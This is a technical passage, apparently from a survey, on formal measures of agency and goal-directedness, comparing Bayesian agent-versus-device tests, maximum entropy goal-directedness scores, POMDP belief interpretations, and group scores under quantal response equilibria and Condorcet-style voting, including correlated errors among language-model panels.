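A Solomonoff prior covers every rule that a computer could carry out and gives each rule a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program. If a 100-bit program describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's loss by at most 100 × 0.693 ≈ 69 nats, however long the record is. The same prior can apply to utility functions.

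Under a Solomonoff prior, the device class also contains the agents, because a program that reads a utility function, plans and outputs the best action is itself an input-output rule. If the planning part takes c bits, every agent description of ℓ bits has a device counterpart of ℓ + c bits. The probability that the device mixture assigns to the observed behaviour, M_d, is therefore at least 2^−c times the agent mixture's probability, M_g, so the odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c. This limit is very high for a planner of any realistic length, but it is fixed. Once nearly all the device mixture's weight is on programs that contain the planner, further behaviour adds no evidence for an agent.

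A speed prior also penalises computation time. Planning takes many steps, so a device that plans internally gets a low weight, and the ceiling largely disappears. But the calculation doesn't penalise the agent side for the time needed to find optimal actions, so almost anything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a lower weight to compensate, for example 2^−2ℓ for a utility function of ℓ bits. They don't argue for that exact figure, and a different one would move the line between agents and devices.

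### An answer relative to the observer

The results of the 2018 paper, subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency", depend on the observer's starting assumptions in ways that are easy to calculate. Someone who started by believing that only one such system in a thousand is an agent would, after watching the straight walk to the balloon, assign a 49% probability to agency instead of 99.9%. Someone who started with even odds but spread the probability of agency equally over 4,000 goals would also arrive at 49%, if the extra goals predicted the path badly.

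In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) argue that the dependence is more fundamental. They show that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment, where the environment is whatever the observer supposes the system believes in. They call this a "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to the Bayesian approach, because it means that optimality for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems.

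The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), gives the proof. For any deterministic policy, it constructs a world where each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the system does exactly what the policy prescribes. After the first deviation, success is impossible at every later step. The goal is to succeed at least once. The policy achieves this with probability 1. Any other policy does worse because it has some chance of deviating before the first success.

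The construction is a new form of the utility function for "doing what one did", and it carries over to Orseau and colleagues' general version, where a utility function may depend on the system's own actions. For any deterministic device, there is a utility function that equals 1 whenever the system outputs what the device would output. This function's program is a fixed number of bits longer than the device's, so under Solomonoff priors the odds for such a device can't exceed a constant multiplied by T + 1 (the factor for the unknown error rate), just as the odds for an agent can't exceed 2^c.

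This weakens the idea that behaviour alone reveals which systems are agents. It is less of a problem for using the method to compare descriptions, which always relied on giving some goals more weight than others. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework does not determine which attributions are better. They suspect that attributing to a real system the belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely, if ever, be useful, and that taking into account the limits on what agents can remember and compute may help solve the problem.

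One of their examples shows why such limits matter. A driver with no memory faces a row of identical exits and wants to leave at the second. The driver's only optimal policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If we judged the driver by the standard of a planner that can count exits, half of the driver's choices would be errors, and the driver would look random.

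*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) generalises the point about observers, arguing that any attribution of agency depends on four prior choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be understood as having the goal of doing so. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work. The choices are easy to see in the gridworld because the method takes the boundary as given and the mixtures fix which goals count.

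*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead sorts systems into three classes by mechanism. Class I systems react without memory, and Class II systems have internal states but fixed rules. Class III systems, the only ones that can be agents, change their own rules as a result of their activity.

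The thermostat fails that test, but its class is still unclear. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A thermostat with separate thresholds for switching on and off needs to remember its state, which might explain the difference. The two approaches give different results for a trained network with fixed weights, such as the one that chooses moves in AlphaGo. Its rules don't change as it plays, so it can't be Class III, but Orseau and colleagues treat it as the clear case for a description in terms of goals. Knowing the goal helps predict the next move whether or not the weights can change. The mechanism matters more for questions of responsibility or moral status, which Kagan and colleagues also consider.

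### Comparison with MEG

MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG can be read as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, which makes it similar to the Bayesian method with random behaviour as the only rival. But MEG measures how much the goal helps with each prediction, whereas the Bayesian probability measures how sure an observer should be. For example, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 nats per run, however many runs the observer watches. If it reaches the cheese in 80 runs out of 100, the closed formula favours that one goal over random behaviour by 17.0 nats, or about 23 million to 1. With more runs, these odds keep rising, while an estimate of MEG settles near a fixed value.

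The Bayesian figure of 17.0 nats is 2.3 less than the 19.3 nats obtained by multiplying the MEG of about 0.19 by 100. It is lower because the Bayesian formula averages over possible error rates, since the rate isn't known beforehand. MEG is calculated with the rationality parameter that best fits the data, so fitting it to a single recording always gives 0.69 nats for this mouse. The Bayesian formula gives a single successful run a likelihood of 1/2, the same as chance, so averaging is safer for short records.

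Comparing the agent description with an explicit device description can overturn MEG's verdict. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the highest possible MEG for its one decision. But like the thermostat, it has two possible observations and two actions, and the rule "go to the side where the cheese is" describes it as well as any goal. When the rules and goals match, the Bayesian comparison leaves the probability that the mouse is an agent at one half. MEG has no penalty for behaviour that a simple rule would explain, but it needs no list of rules, and nobody can change the score by making the device description stronger or weaker.

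The two methods also treat mistakes differently. The Bayesian method treats every wrong action as equally likely, however much reward it loses. MEG's model agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses. This is probably why the CliffWorld agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 nats on MEG for its true reward. A model with a flat error rate would gain about 1.04 nats on every move for which one direction is best, and crossing the grid takes at least nine moves. That model fits this agent better because the experimenters generated its errors at a flat rate. MEG's model would probably fit better for a system that takes more care when more is at stake.

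### Testing for consistent beliefs

Both measures are based on the predictions that follow from attributing a goal to a system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) asks whether an observer can consistently describe a system's internal states as the beliefs of a rational agent. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world and must infer it from its inputs.

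Their test assumes that the observer knows the system's internal workings, which they call a strong assumption. The observer assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states of some POMDP. The interpretation must meet two conditions. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule requires. In every state, the system's output must be the optimal action for the assigned belief.

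Biehl and Virgo demonstrate this with a machine whose internal state is one number between 0 and 1. It outputs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. The number can be interpreted as the probability that a hidden variable has the first of two values, and it changes after every input exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Because they built the machine from the known solution to a textbook problem, it shows that such systems exist but doesn't show that the test can find agents among unfamiliar machines.

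The test requires beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so a system may qualify even if the world it "believes" in is nothing like its real surroundings. A wrong model of the environment would, however, spoil the predictions on which MEG and the Bayesian comparison rely. But the test also requires exact updating and optimal action, so a system that errs once in a thousand steps fails for that POMDP, and the test doesn't measure how close it came.

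The test also doesn't usually pick out one interpretation. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced the belief half of the test and found that a system may have several consistent interpretations, with nothing in its dynamics to settle which is correct. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) links the same notion of interpretation to control theory. The internal model principle is roughly that a controller able to cancel a class of disturbances must contain a model of what generates them. For some regulators, this link gives a basis in the mechanism for attributing beliefs, but the observer still has to choose among the interpretations that fit.

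## From one policy to a group's joint behaviour

An analyst can apply MEG to a group without changing the formula, because the definition by MacDermott and colleagues does not require all the decisions to belong to one system. Drawing the diagram is harder. The analyst must decide what the group does, what it observes and what it might be trying to affect, and the same behaviour can score anything from zero to the maximum depending on these choices. The group scores below are calculated from the definition, not taken from published results.

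### Drawing the diagram

A group's joint policy gives the probability of each combination of its members' actions. Three members with two options each have eight combinations, so their score can be at most ln 8 = 2.08 nats. But some groups produce a single output, such as a panel's recommendation between two options. If the analyst treats the recommendation as the group's action, the group has an ordinary single policy with a maximum score of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and the calculation no longer includes the members' individual actions. This is enough for predicting the recommendation, but it hides much of what the members do. In a majority vote, for instance, changing one ballot often doesn't change the result.

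The observations assigned to each agent matter just as much. Suppose two mice each move left or right, the cheese is on the same side for both, and only one mouse can see it. That mouse always goes to the cheese, while the other moves at random. Let the utility be the number of mice that reach the cheese. If the diagram gives each mouse only what it sees, the score is 0.693 nats. The goal perfectly predicts the sighted mouse's move but doesn't help predict the blind mouse's, because either move is equally likely to reach the cheese. If the analyst pools the observations, as if both mice could see the cheese, the score drops to 0.262 nats. The blind mouse's ignorance now looks like incompetence, and in the best-fitting model each mouse finds the cheese 75% of the time.

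Target variables that suit a member's score may not suit the group's. This problem arises only with groups, because one member's action is part of the world for the other members. An analyst could reasonably ask whether one AI agent tries to get a second agent to approve its work. But for the pair as a group, the approval is one of its own actions. A utility function over the approval would let the group "want" to do what it did, which the restriction on target variables should prevent.

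### One planner or several choosers

The single-planner model treats the members' actions as one combined action chosen by one decision-maker. If o is everything the planner observes, the probability of the combination a₁, …, aₙ is

π_β(a₁, …, aₙ | o) = exp(β · E[U | a₁, …, aₙ, o]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′₁, …, a′ₙ, o])

where the sum runs over all combinations. This is the softmax from the single mouse with a longer list of options. If the planner sees the complete state of the world at each step, the group is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the published algorithm works as it stands.

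In the separate-choice model, the members share a utility function, but each chooses independently, based on what it observes. Each model agent is now a set of policies, one for each member. For every attainable expected utility, the analyst takes the set with the highest total entropy among those that attain it.

The two models can give very different results. Suppose two members each choose A or B, with a utility of +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. One pair has a loose convention of choosing A, which each member independently does 80% of the time. Another pair always matches because both members see the same fair coin flip and choose A on heads and B on tails.

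| Behaviour | Single-planner score | Separate-choice score |
|---|---|---|
| Each member chooses A 80% of the time | 0.066 | 0.385 |
| Both follow the coin, which the diagram omits | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both follow the coin, which the diagram includes | 0.693 | 1.386 |

A single planner who wants the actions to match has no reason to prefer A to B, so the convention is mostly unexplained. In the separate-choice model, a member who expects the other to choose A has good reason to choose A too, so the shared goal explains the convention. With the coin, the results reverse. Independent choosers who can't see a coin can match reliably only by always choosing the same letter, so the pair scores zero if the diagram omits the coin. If the diagram includes it, the same behaviour gets the highest possible score.

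So neither score bounds the other. The single-planner score measures how well one can predict the group by treating it as one decision-maker. The separate-choice score measures how well one can predict it by assuming that all its members want the same thing and anticipate each other. When members cannot communicate, the single-planner model assumes a degree of coordination they may be unable to achieve.

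### Softmax responses to one another

The separate-choice model agents have a form that game theorists have studied for decades. To find it, hold every member's policy fixed except one. The group's expected utility is then a linear function of the remaining member's probabilities, just as it was for the single mouse, and the most random policy for that member is again a softmax. The same must be true of each member in turn, or the group's total entropy could be higher at the same expected utility. So, leaving aside some degenerate cases,

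π_i(a_i | o_i) = exp(β · E[U | a_i, o_i, π_−i]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′_i, o_i, π_−i])

for every member i, where π_−i stands for the policies of all the others. The sum runs over member i's own options.

All members have the same β. If their β values differed, one member would give up more randomness than another for each unit of utility, and the group could become more random overall by shifting some of the work from the first member to the second.

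In *Information Theory*, Wolpert derived these equations from the principle of maximum entropy. He asked what an observer should infer about players who choose independently, given only their average utilities. If all the players share one utility function, as in his "team games", the answer is the condition above. He also used a standard fixed-point theorem to show that at least one solution exists for every non-negative β.

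A solution of this kind is a logit quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the idea for players who make mistakes and fitted it to experimental data. Each player favours strategies with higher expected utility and assumes that the others do too, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies consistent with those assumptions. Players may have different utility functions, and the separate-choice model is the special case in which they share a payoff.

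*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves a matching result for groups that act over many steps. The team tries to maximise its shared reward plus a bonus for the randomness of each member's policy. If no member can improve this total by changing its policy alone, every member is playing a softmax response to the others. As in soft value iteration, the value of an action includes the bonus for randomness at later steps. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on simulating road traffic, defines the equilibrium over many steps for agents with different goals.

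### More than one solution

In a Markov decision process, the most random policy for each expected utility is unique, but the proof relies on expected utility being linear in the policy. If the members of a group choose separately, expected utility contains products of their probabilities, so the proof no longer applies.

In the matching game, a single value of β can give more than one prediction. If β is 1 or less, the softmax equations have only one solution, in which both members choose at random. At β = 1.155 there are three solutions: both choose at random, both choose A 80% of the time, or both choose B 80% of the time. The last two have the same expected utility, 0.36, and the same entropy, which is the highest possible for a pair of separate policies with that utility. MEG is still well defined, because the formula takes the best prediction from all the model agents.

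The published algorithm, which raises β whenever the observed group does better than the model, can also fail. Suppose the analyst computes the model's policies by starting both members with a 50% chance of choosing A and updating each in response to the other. Neither member has a reason to favour A or B, so both stay at 50% for any β. The algorithm keeps raising β and returns a score of zero for a pair whose true score is 0.385. Trying a few different starting points would solve the problem here, but might not in a larger game.

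*Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) maps the solutions of a two-player game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The game has either one solution or three, depending on how rational each player is. Where the number of solutions changes, an infinitesimal change in rationality can make the players' expected utilities jump. A small error in estimating β could therefore produce a very different prediction.

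The softmax condition is also necessary but not sufficient, which matters for groups that have settled on a bad convention. Liu and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The reward is 5 for matching on A, 10 for B and 20 for C, and once the agents match, neither can gain by switching alone. They calculate that if both agents start by choosing A 60% of the time, two existing training methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, lead them to always choose A.

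A smaller game shows how such a group would score. Matching on A gives a utility of 1, matching on B gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. Suppose a pair always chooses A, so its utility is 1. In the most random separate policies that average 1, each member chooses B two-thirds of the time, so these policies assign the pair's actual behaviour a probability of only one in nine. Across all levels of success, the model that comes closest to the pair's behaviour gives a score of about 0.31 nats out of a possible 1.39. Its β is negative because it does slightly worse than random play.

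Yet "always A" also solves the softmax equations, with an infinite β. If the analyst accepts every solution as a model agent, the pair scores the full 1.39. The lower score follows the published definition and reflects that the pair does only a little better than chance, while the higher score reflects that each member does the best it can given the other. An analyst who reports a separate-choice score should say which one it is.

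Making the class of models much wider than this would be a mistake. Quantal response equilibria need not use softmax, and other assumptions about the players' errors give other equilibria. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that, without further assumptions, the concept can fit any behaviour in any game of this type. If the score were computed by searching over every possible pattern of errors, every group would get a perfect score for every goal. Fixing the softmax form and using one β for the whole group prevents this.

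### The effect of size

Two mice are in separate grids, so neither can affect the other. Each grid has its own cheese, and each mouse goes towards its cheese 80% of the time. Measured separately, each mouse scores 0.193 nats. If the analyst treats them as a group whose utility is the total amount of cheese, they score 0.385 under both the single-planner and separate-choice models. A group of four such mice scores 0.771, which is more than the 0.693 of one mouse that always goes towards its cheese.

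The mice are the same as before, but they are now measured together. Each extra decision raises the maximum possible score, so we should expect almost any collection of competent individuals to score higher as a group than any of its members does alone.

The obvious correction is to divide by that ceiling. One mouse then has a normalised score of 0.193/0.693 = 0.278. The pair's score is also 0.385/1.386 = 0.278, and adding more identical mice does not change it.

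Normalising works less well if the members differ. Suppose one mouse finds its cheese 95% of the time and the other 65%. Their individual scores are 0.495 and 0.046, a total of 0.540, but their group score is only 0.385. This is because the model uses a single β for both mice, and the pair collects as much cheese on average as two mice that each succeed 80% of the time.

If the analyst allows any utility function of the two outcomes instead of fixing one in advance, the group's score rises to 0.540. The best-fitting function assigns nearly five times as much value to the better mouse's cheese as to the other's. This difference reflects that mouse's greater skill at finding cheese, not favouritism.

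Increasing a group's size can also lower its raw score. For the goal of maximising total cheese, a group of one perfect mouse and nine that move at random scores 0.050 nats, far below the perfect mouse's 0.693, because the model assigns all ten the same slight competence. The group's normalised score is 0.007. If the utility function can ignore the nine random mice, the raw score returns to 0.693 and the normalised score is 0.1.

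Even a flawless group can have a normalised score below 1. In the matching game, no pair can score above 0.5 for matching under the single-planner model, because two combinations are equally good.

Raw scores for groups and members therefore can't be compared, and normalised scores can be compared only with care. Normalising removes the effect of adding similar members, but not the effects of uneven skill, idle members or goals that several combinations satisfy equally well.

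### Bayesian rivals for a group

The Bayesian method has a different problem with size. Orseau and colleagues compare one agent with one device, but a group might be one agent, several agents with separate goals, several separate devices, or one joint device that maps inputs to combinations of actions. They tested only single systems, so the likelihoods below are again calculations from their formulas.

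Suppose the members of a group face the same situation ten times and take the same combination of actions every time. That combination is best for exactly one of four possible group goals. As separate agents, the members each have four possible goals of their own. When a member has four actions to choose from, each of its goals favours a different action.

| Description of the group | Two members, two actions each | Two members, four actions each | Five members, two actions each |
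|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1/44 | 1/44 | 1/44 |
| Separate agents | 1/121 | 1/1,936 | 1/161,051 |
| Separate devices | 1/121 | 1/81,796 | 1/161,051 |
| One joint device | 1/286 | 1/3,268,760 | 1/1,121,099,408 |

The figure for one agent comes from a factor of 1/4 for the choice of goal and a factor of 1/11 for the unknown error rate. The other three goals add almost nothing. The figure doesn't depend on the size of the group, because the goal specifies the whole combination at once.

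The joint device has to learn the combination by repetition. With five members there are 32 combinations, so the device model gives the observed one a probability of 1/32 on the first occasion, 2/33 on the second and 3/34 on the third. Over ten occasions the product is about one in 1.1 billion. If the joint device is the only alternative, the odds for one agent rise from 6.5 to 1 with two members to about 25 million to 1 with five. Nearly all of that rise comes from the low probabilities the device model assigns when there are many combinations. A large group that did the same thing every day would look like an agent on this comparison, whether or not it had a goal.

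Separate devices are a much better rival. With five members, they reduce the odds in favour of the group being an agent from 25 million to 1 to about 3,700 to 1. The choice of rivals also affects the result for small groups. With two members and two actions each, an analyst who starts with even odds between one agent and a joint device ends up 87% sure that the pair is an agent. An analyst who starts with equal weight on all four descriptions ends up 53% sure.

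In the two-action columns, separate agents do exactly as well as separate devices. The formula treats reliable failure as evidence of a goal, so a member that always does B gets a likelihood of 1/11 whether the assumed goal favours A or B. A choice between two actions in a single situation can't show which goal a member has, or whether it has one.

With four actions, the descriptions can be told apart, and the results show why the comparison must include "several agents, each with its own goal". The odds in favour of one agent over the best alternative are about 1,900 to 1 when that description is left out, but only 44 to 1 when it is included. Much of the apparent evidence for a group agent was therefore only evidence that the members were not simple devices. Leaving out this description would make any set of individually purposeful members a candidate for group agency, which confuses distributive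 goals with collective ones.

Comparing the one-agent description with a description of separate agents is still not enough if the members behave perfectly. Suppose that two members with four actions each walk independently to different balloons. An analyst could describe them as one agent that wants the first member at the red balloon and the second at the blue one. There are 16 such pairs of goals, so the likelihood for one agent is 1/16 × 1/11 = 1/176, against 1/1,936 for two separate agents. The likelihood for one agent is 11 times higher only because that description has one unknown error rate instead of two.

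Mistakes provide better evidence. If each member makes one mistake in its ten moves, and the mistakes come at different times, the behaviour is very slightly more probable with separate agents (1 in 1,742,400) than with a single agent (1 in 1,782,000). With two mistakes each, all at different times, the evidence favours separate agents by about 6 to 1. But if each member makes one mistake and both come at the same time, the evidence favours a single agent by 66 to 1.

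This is what one would hope for. A single decision-maker that loses track of its goal will tend to misdirect all its members at once, whereas independent agents will usually go wrong independently. It also suggests that an investigator should cause errors deliberately, by distracting or delaying one member and watching the others. (A shared distraction could make independent agents err together too, so the timing of mistakes is not conclusive by itself.)

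Another remedy is to give separate agents a common error rate. For two members with two actions each, and with half of each member's goals favouring each action, this raises the likelihood under the separate-agents hypothesis from 1/121 to 1/42, slightly above the 1/44 under the one-agent hypothesis. For five members it rises to 1/816, and the odds in favour of one agent fall from about 3,700:1 to 19:1. The one-agent hypothesis's remaining advantage is more defensible because the analyst listed only four group goals beforehand, and one of them correctly specified what all five members would do.

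### Two mice that watch each other

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to measure. They imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows its position, but each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. In the diagram, arrows run from each mouse's decision to the other's and form a loop, so one can no longer calculate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probability tables for the separate variables. Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a sign that the diagrams behind MEG suit only a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it.

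The loop can be avoided. If the mice decide simultaneously, neither can see the other's decision before making its own, so the diagram should have no arrow between the decisions. If one mouse moves first, there is one arrow. If they watch each other over several steps, the arrows run from each mouse's earlier moves to the other's later ones, which doesn't create a loop either.

The mice's policies can still depend on each other, and this is the more serious part of the objection. In the competitive version of the example, mouse b sees mouse a walk away from the cheese. Mouse a may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The best action for b depends on a's policy, which may depend on what a expects b to do, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard note that models in which agents explicitly represent each other's beliefs need a great deal of computation as the levels of reasoning increase.

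Equilibrium models avoid the infinite regress by looking for policies in which every member responds to what the others actually do, rather than representing each level of reasoning. In the cooperative version, both mice benefit if either finds the cheese. If a single choice takes a mouse to the cheese or away from it, success is certain when one mouse always goes to the cheese and the other moves at random. Either mouse can take either role, so there are two solutions.

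When members have different goals, Wolpert and colleagues give each player its own utility function and its own β. Their argument also suggests a way to score one member by itself. They assume that a player would respond in the same way if the other players were replaced with an inanimate system that produced the same actions with the same probabilities. An analyst who knows mouse b's policy can likewise treat b as part of mouse a's environment and calculate an ordinary MEG score for a.

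Rajcic and Søgaard object to the assumptions of the game-theoretic approach, such as common knowledge and a fixed choice between cooperation and competition. This objection is less damaging to a score based on prediction. The separate-choice model assumes that members anticipate one another correctly. If they don't, the model will usually predict their behaviour less well and the score will fall, which is informative. But a low score could mean either that the members don't share the goal or that they share it and misjudge each other.

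The amount of computation needed to find the score is a more serious problem. Ten members with four options each have more than a million combined actions at every step, and a single planner has to compare them all. The separate-choice model needs only ten lists of four probabilities for each situation, but calculating the expected utility of each option can still require averaging over everything the other members might do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one exact method, which solves a game piece by piece, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

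Approximate methods go somewhat further. Liu and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges to a quantal response equilibrium for teams with a shared reward, and they ran an algorithm derived from it on six sets of test problems, including simulated football and the video game StarCraft. The method finds only one equilibrium, so an analyst who accepts every equilibrium as a model agent would get a lower bound on the group's score.

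Other work infers goals from the behaviour of several interacting agents. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) addresses both this problem and that of predicting behaviour from known goals. It proves that its equilibrium is the same as an ordinary equilibrium of a game with modified costs, so existing methods for solving games may apply. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) studies the inference problem in one-step games with only one equilibrium. This condition removes the ambiguity about which equilibrium to use, but excludes games like the matching game, in which members can settle on one of several conventions.

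## Whether a group can score higher than every member

A group can score higher than every one of its members. One reason is that a group makes more decisions, but it can also happen when the group and each member face a single choice between the same two options, if the members make different mistakes and vote. A pair can also score well when each member looks random alone. But three members with perfect scores can form a group that scores zero. As before, the group scores are new calculations from the definition by MacDermott and colleagues.

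### Voting on one answer

Three members each answer a question that has two possible answers. Each member sees the question, gives the right answer 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. The group gives whichever answer most members chose, so it is right if all three members are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Let the utility be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each member then scores 0.193 nats, like the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. The group also chooses between two options, and it is right 89.6% of the time. Its score is ln 2 minus the entropy of that choice, or 0.693 − 0.334 = 0.359 nats. With five such members, the group is right 94.2% of the time and scores 0.472 nats.

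This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. Suppose each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right increases from each odd group size to the next and approaches 1. The group's score therefore approaches 0.693, the maximum for one choice between two options.

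The theorem also works in reverse: when independent members are each usually wrong, majority voting makes the group wrong more often than any of them. If three such members are each right only 20% of the time, their majority is right 10.4% of the time. Unsigned MEG scores reliable failure the same as reliable success, so the group again scores 0.359 and each member 0.193.

The gain also depends on scoring the group's answer rather than its ballots. If an analyst treats the three ballots as three decisions, the separate-choice model gives the group 0.578, exactly three times the score of one member, and normalising removes the difference. The gain arises because voting concentrates some of the predictability of the three ballots in one answer, not because the members become better at their task.

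A group that answers well in this way may look divided. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but in about 61% of cases at least two advisers are on each side. If the advisers are less than 80% accurate, such a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 advisers. So an observer who takes visible disagreement to mean that a group has no common goal will be wrong about many groups whose members all want the right answer.

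### Shared mistakes

If the three members always make the same mistakes, the majority is right exactly when each member is, so the group also scores 0.193. If they answer independently on only some questions, the group gains less than it would with fully independent answers. Suppose that on half the questions all three members give a single shared answer, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they answer independently. The group is then right 84.8% of the time and scores 0.267.

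Secret ballots don't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that members who never influence one another can still err together, because they share evidence, concepts or distracting conditions. Restricting the theorem to questions on which all those common causes are the same may make the members independent. But on some of those questions the shared evidence will be misleading, and each member may be wrong more often than right. So it is hard to find a single way of sorting questions that makes members both independent and more often right than wrong, as the theorem assumes.

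Suppose, for example, that three-quarters of the questions are easy and the rest are misleading. Each member is right 95% of the time on the easy questions and 35% of the time on the misleading ones, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. Within each type of question, the members err independently.

| Members | Accuracy, fully independent | Score | Accuracy, some questions misleading | Score |
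|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.800 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.359 | 0.815 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.472 | 0.808 | 0.204 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.547 | 0.800 | 0.192 |
| Very many | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.131 |

When some of the questions are misleading, three members do slightly better than one, but seven do slightly worse. A very large group gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong. This makes it less accurate than any of its members, who get some of the misleading questions right through individual mistakes.

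The average correlation between pairs of members' errors isn't enough to predict the group's score. Suppose each of the three pairs errs together on a different 10% of questions, and nobody errs otherwise. Each member is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is wrong whenever anyone is, so the group is right only 70% of the time and scores 0.082. The correlation between any two members' errors is 0.375. If the members instead copied a shared answer on 37.5% of questions and answered independently on the rest, the correlation would be the same, but the group would be right 86% of the time and score 0.288. If no two members ever erred on the same question, the group would never be wrong.

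Recent tests on language models suggest that correlated errors often remove a group's whole gain over its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate, such as whether one statement follows from another. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and an answer counted as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

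| Dataset | Options | Majority of nine | Best single model | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 3 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 7.6 |

The AlphaNLI figures convert directly to MEG because the task has only two options. The panel would score 0.340 nats and the best model 0.395. If the models had voted independently, the panel would have scored about 0.53.

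On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This means that the share of right votes varies as much from item to item as it would with 2.18 independent voters. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives the underlying formula. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that for N members with accuracy p and average correlation ρ, the variance of that share is

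p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the variance of the share of right votes approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.391, the standard deviation of that share would not fall below about 25 percentage points, however many models joined the panel.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed, so if all nine models preferred a defensible minority reading, they would be counted as making the same mistake. Kohli's simulation of independent voting accounts for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, and this explains only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. But models may find different items hard than people do, so difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than this measure suggests. That would change the explanation of the shortfall, but the panel would still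 have barely beaten its best member on one dataset and lost to it on the other two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

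Unequal skill can also keep a group from outscoring its best member, even when the members' errors are uncorrelated. If one member is right 95% of the time and two are right 65% of the time, all independently, the majority is right 85.5% of the time. Its score is 0.279, above the weaker members' 0.046 but below the best member's 0.495. No other way of combining their answers would beat the best member, whose answer is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong, while two weaker members who agree on the opposite answer shift the odds by a factor of only 3.4. The group does best by always following that member, which at most equals that member's score. Kohli's panel did beat its average member on MNLI, by 72.0% to 67.5%, so whether a group "outperforms its members" can depend on whether that means the average member or every member.

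### Matching without looking coordinated

Voting produces a surplus from members who are each somewhat goal-directed, but the pair from the matching game can have one even though neither member shows any sign of a goal. The two members always choose the same letter because they follow the same fair coin. If the diagram omits the coin, each member seems to choose at random, and neither letter is more likely to match the other's choice, so each member scores zero for the goal of matching. As in the earlier comparison, the single-planner model gives the pair 0.693 and the separate-choice model gives it zero, so the pair has a surplus only under the single-planner model. That surplus remains after normalisation because the members' scores are zero on any scale.

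Once the diagram shows that each member observes the coin, each member scores 0.693 by itself, even though the pair behaves as before. When member 1 sees heads, its only good choice is A, because member 2 will also choose A. The single-planner score is still 0.693, so the group no longer scores higher than its members.

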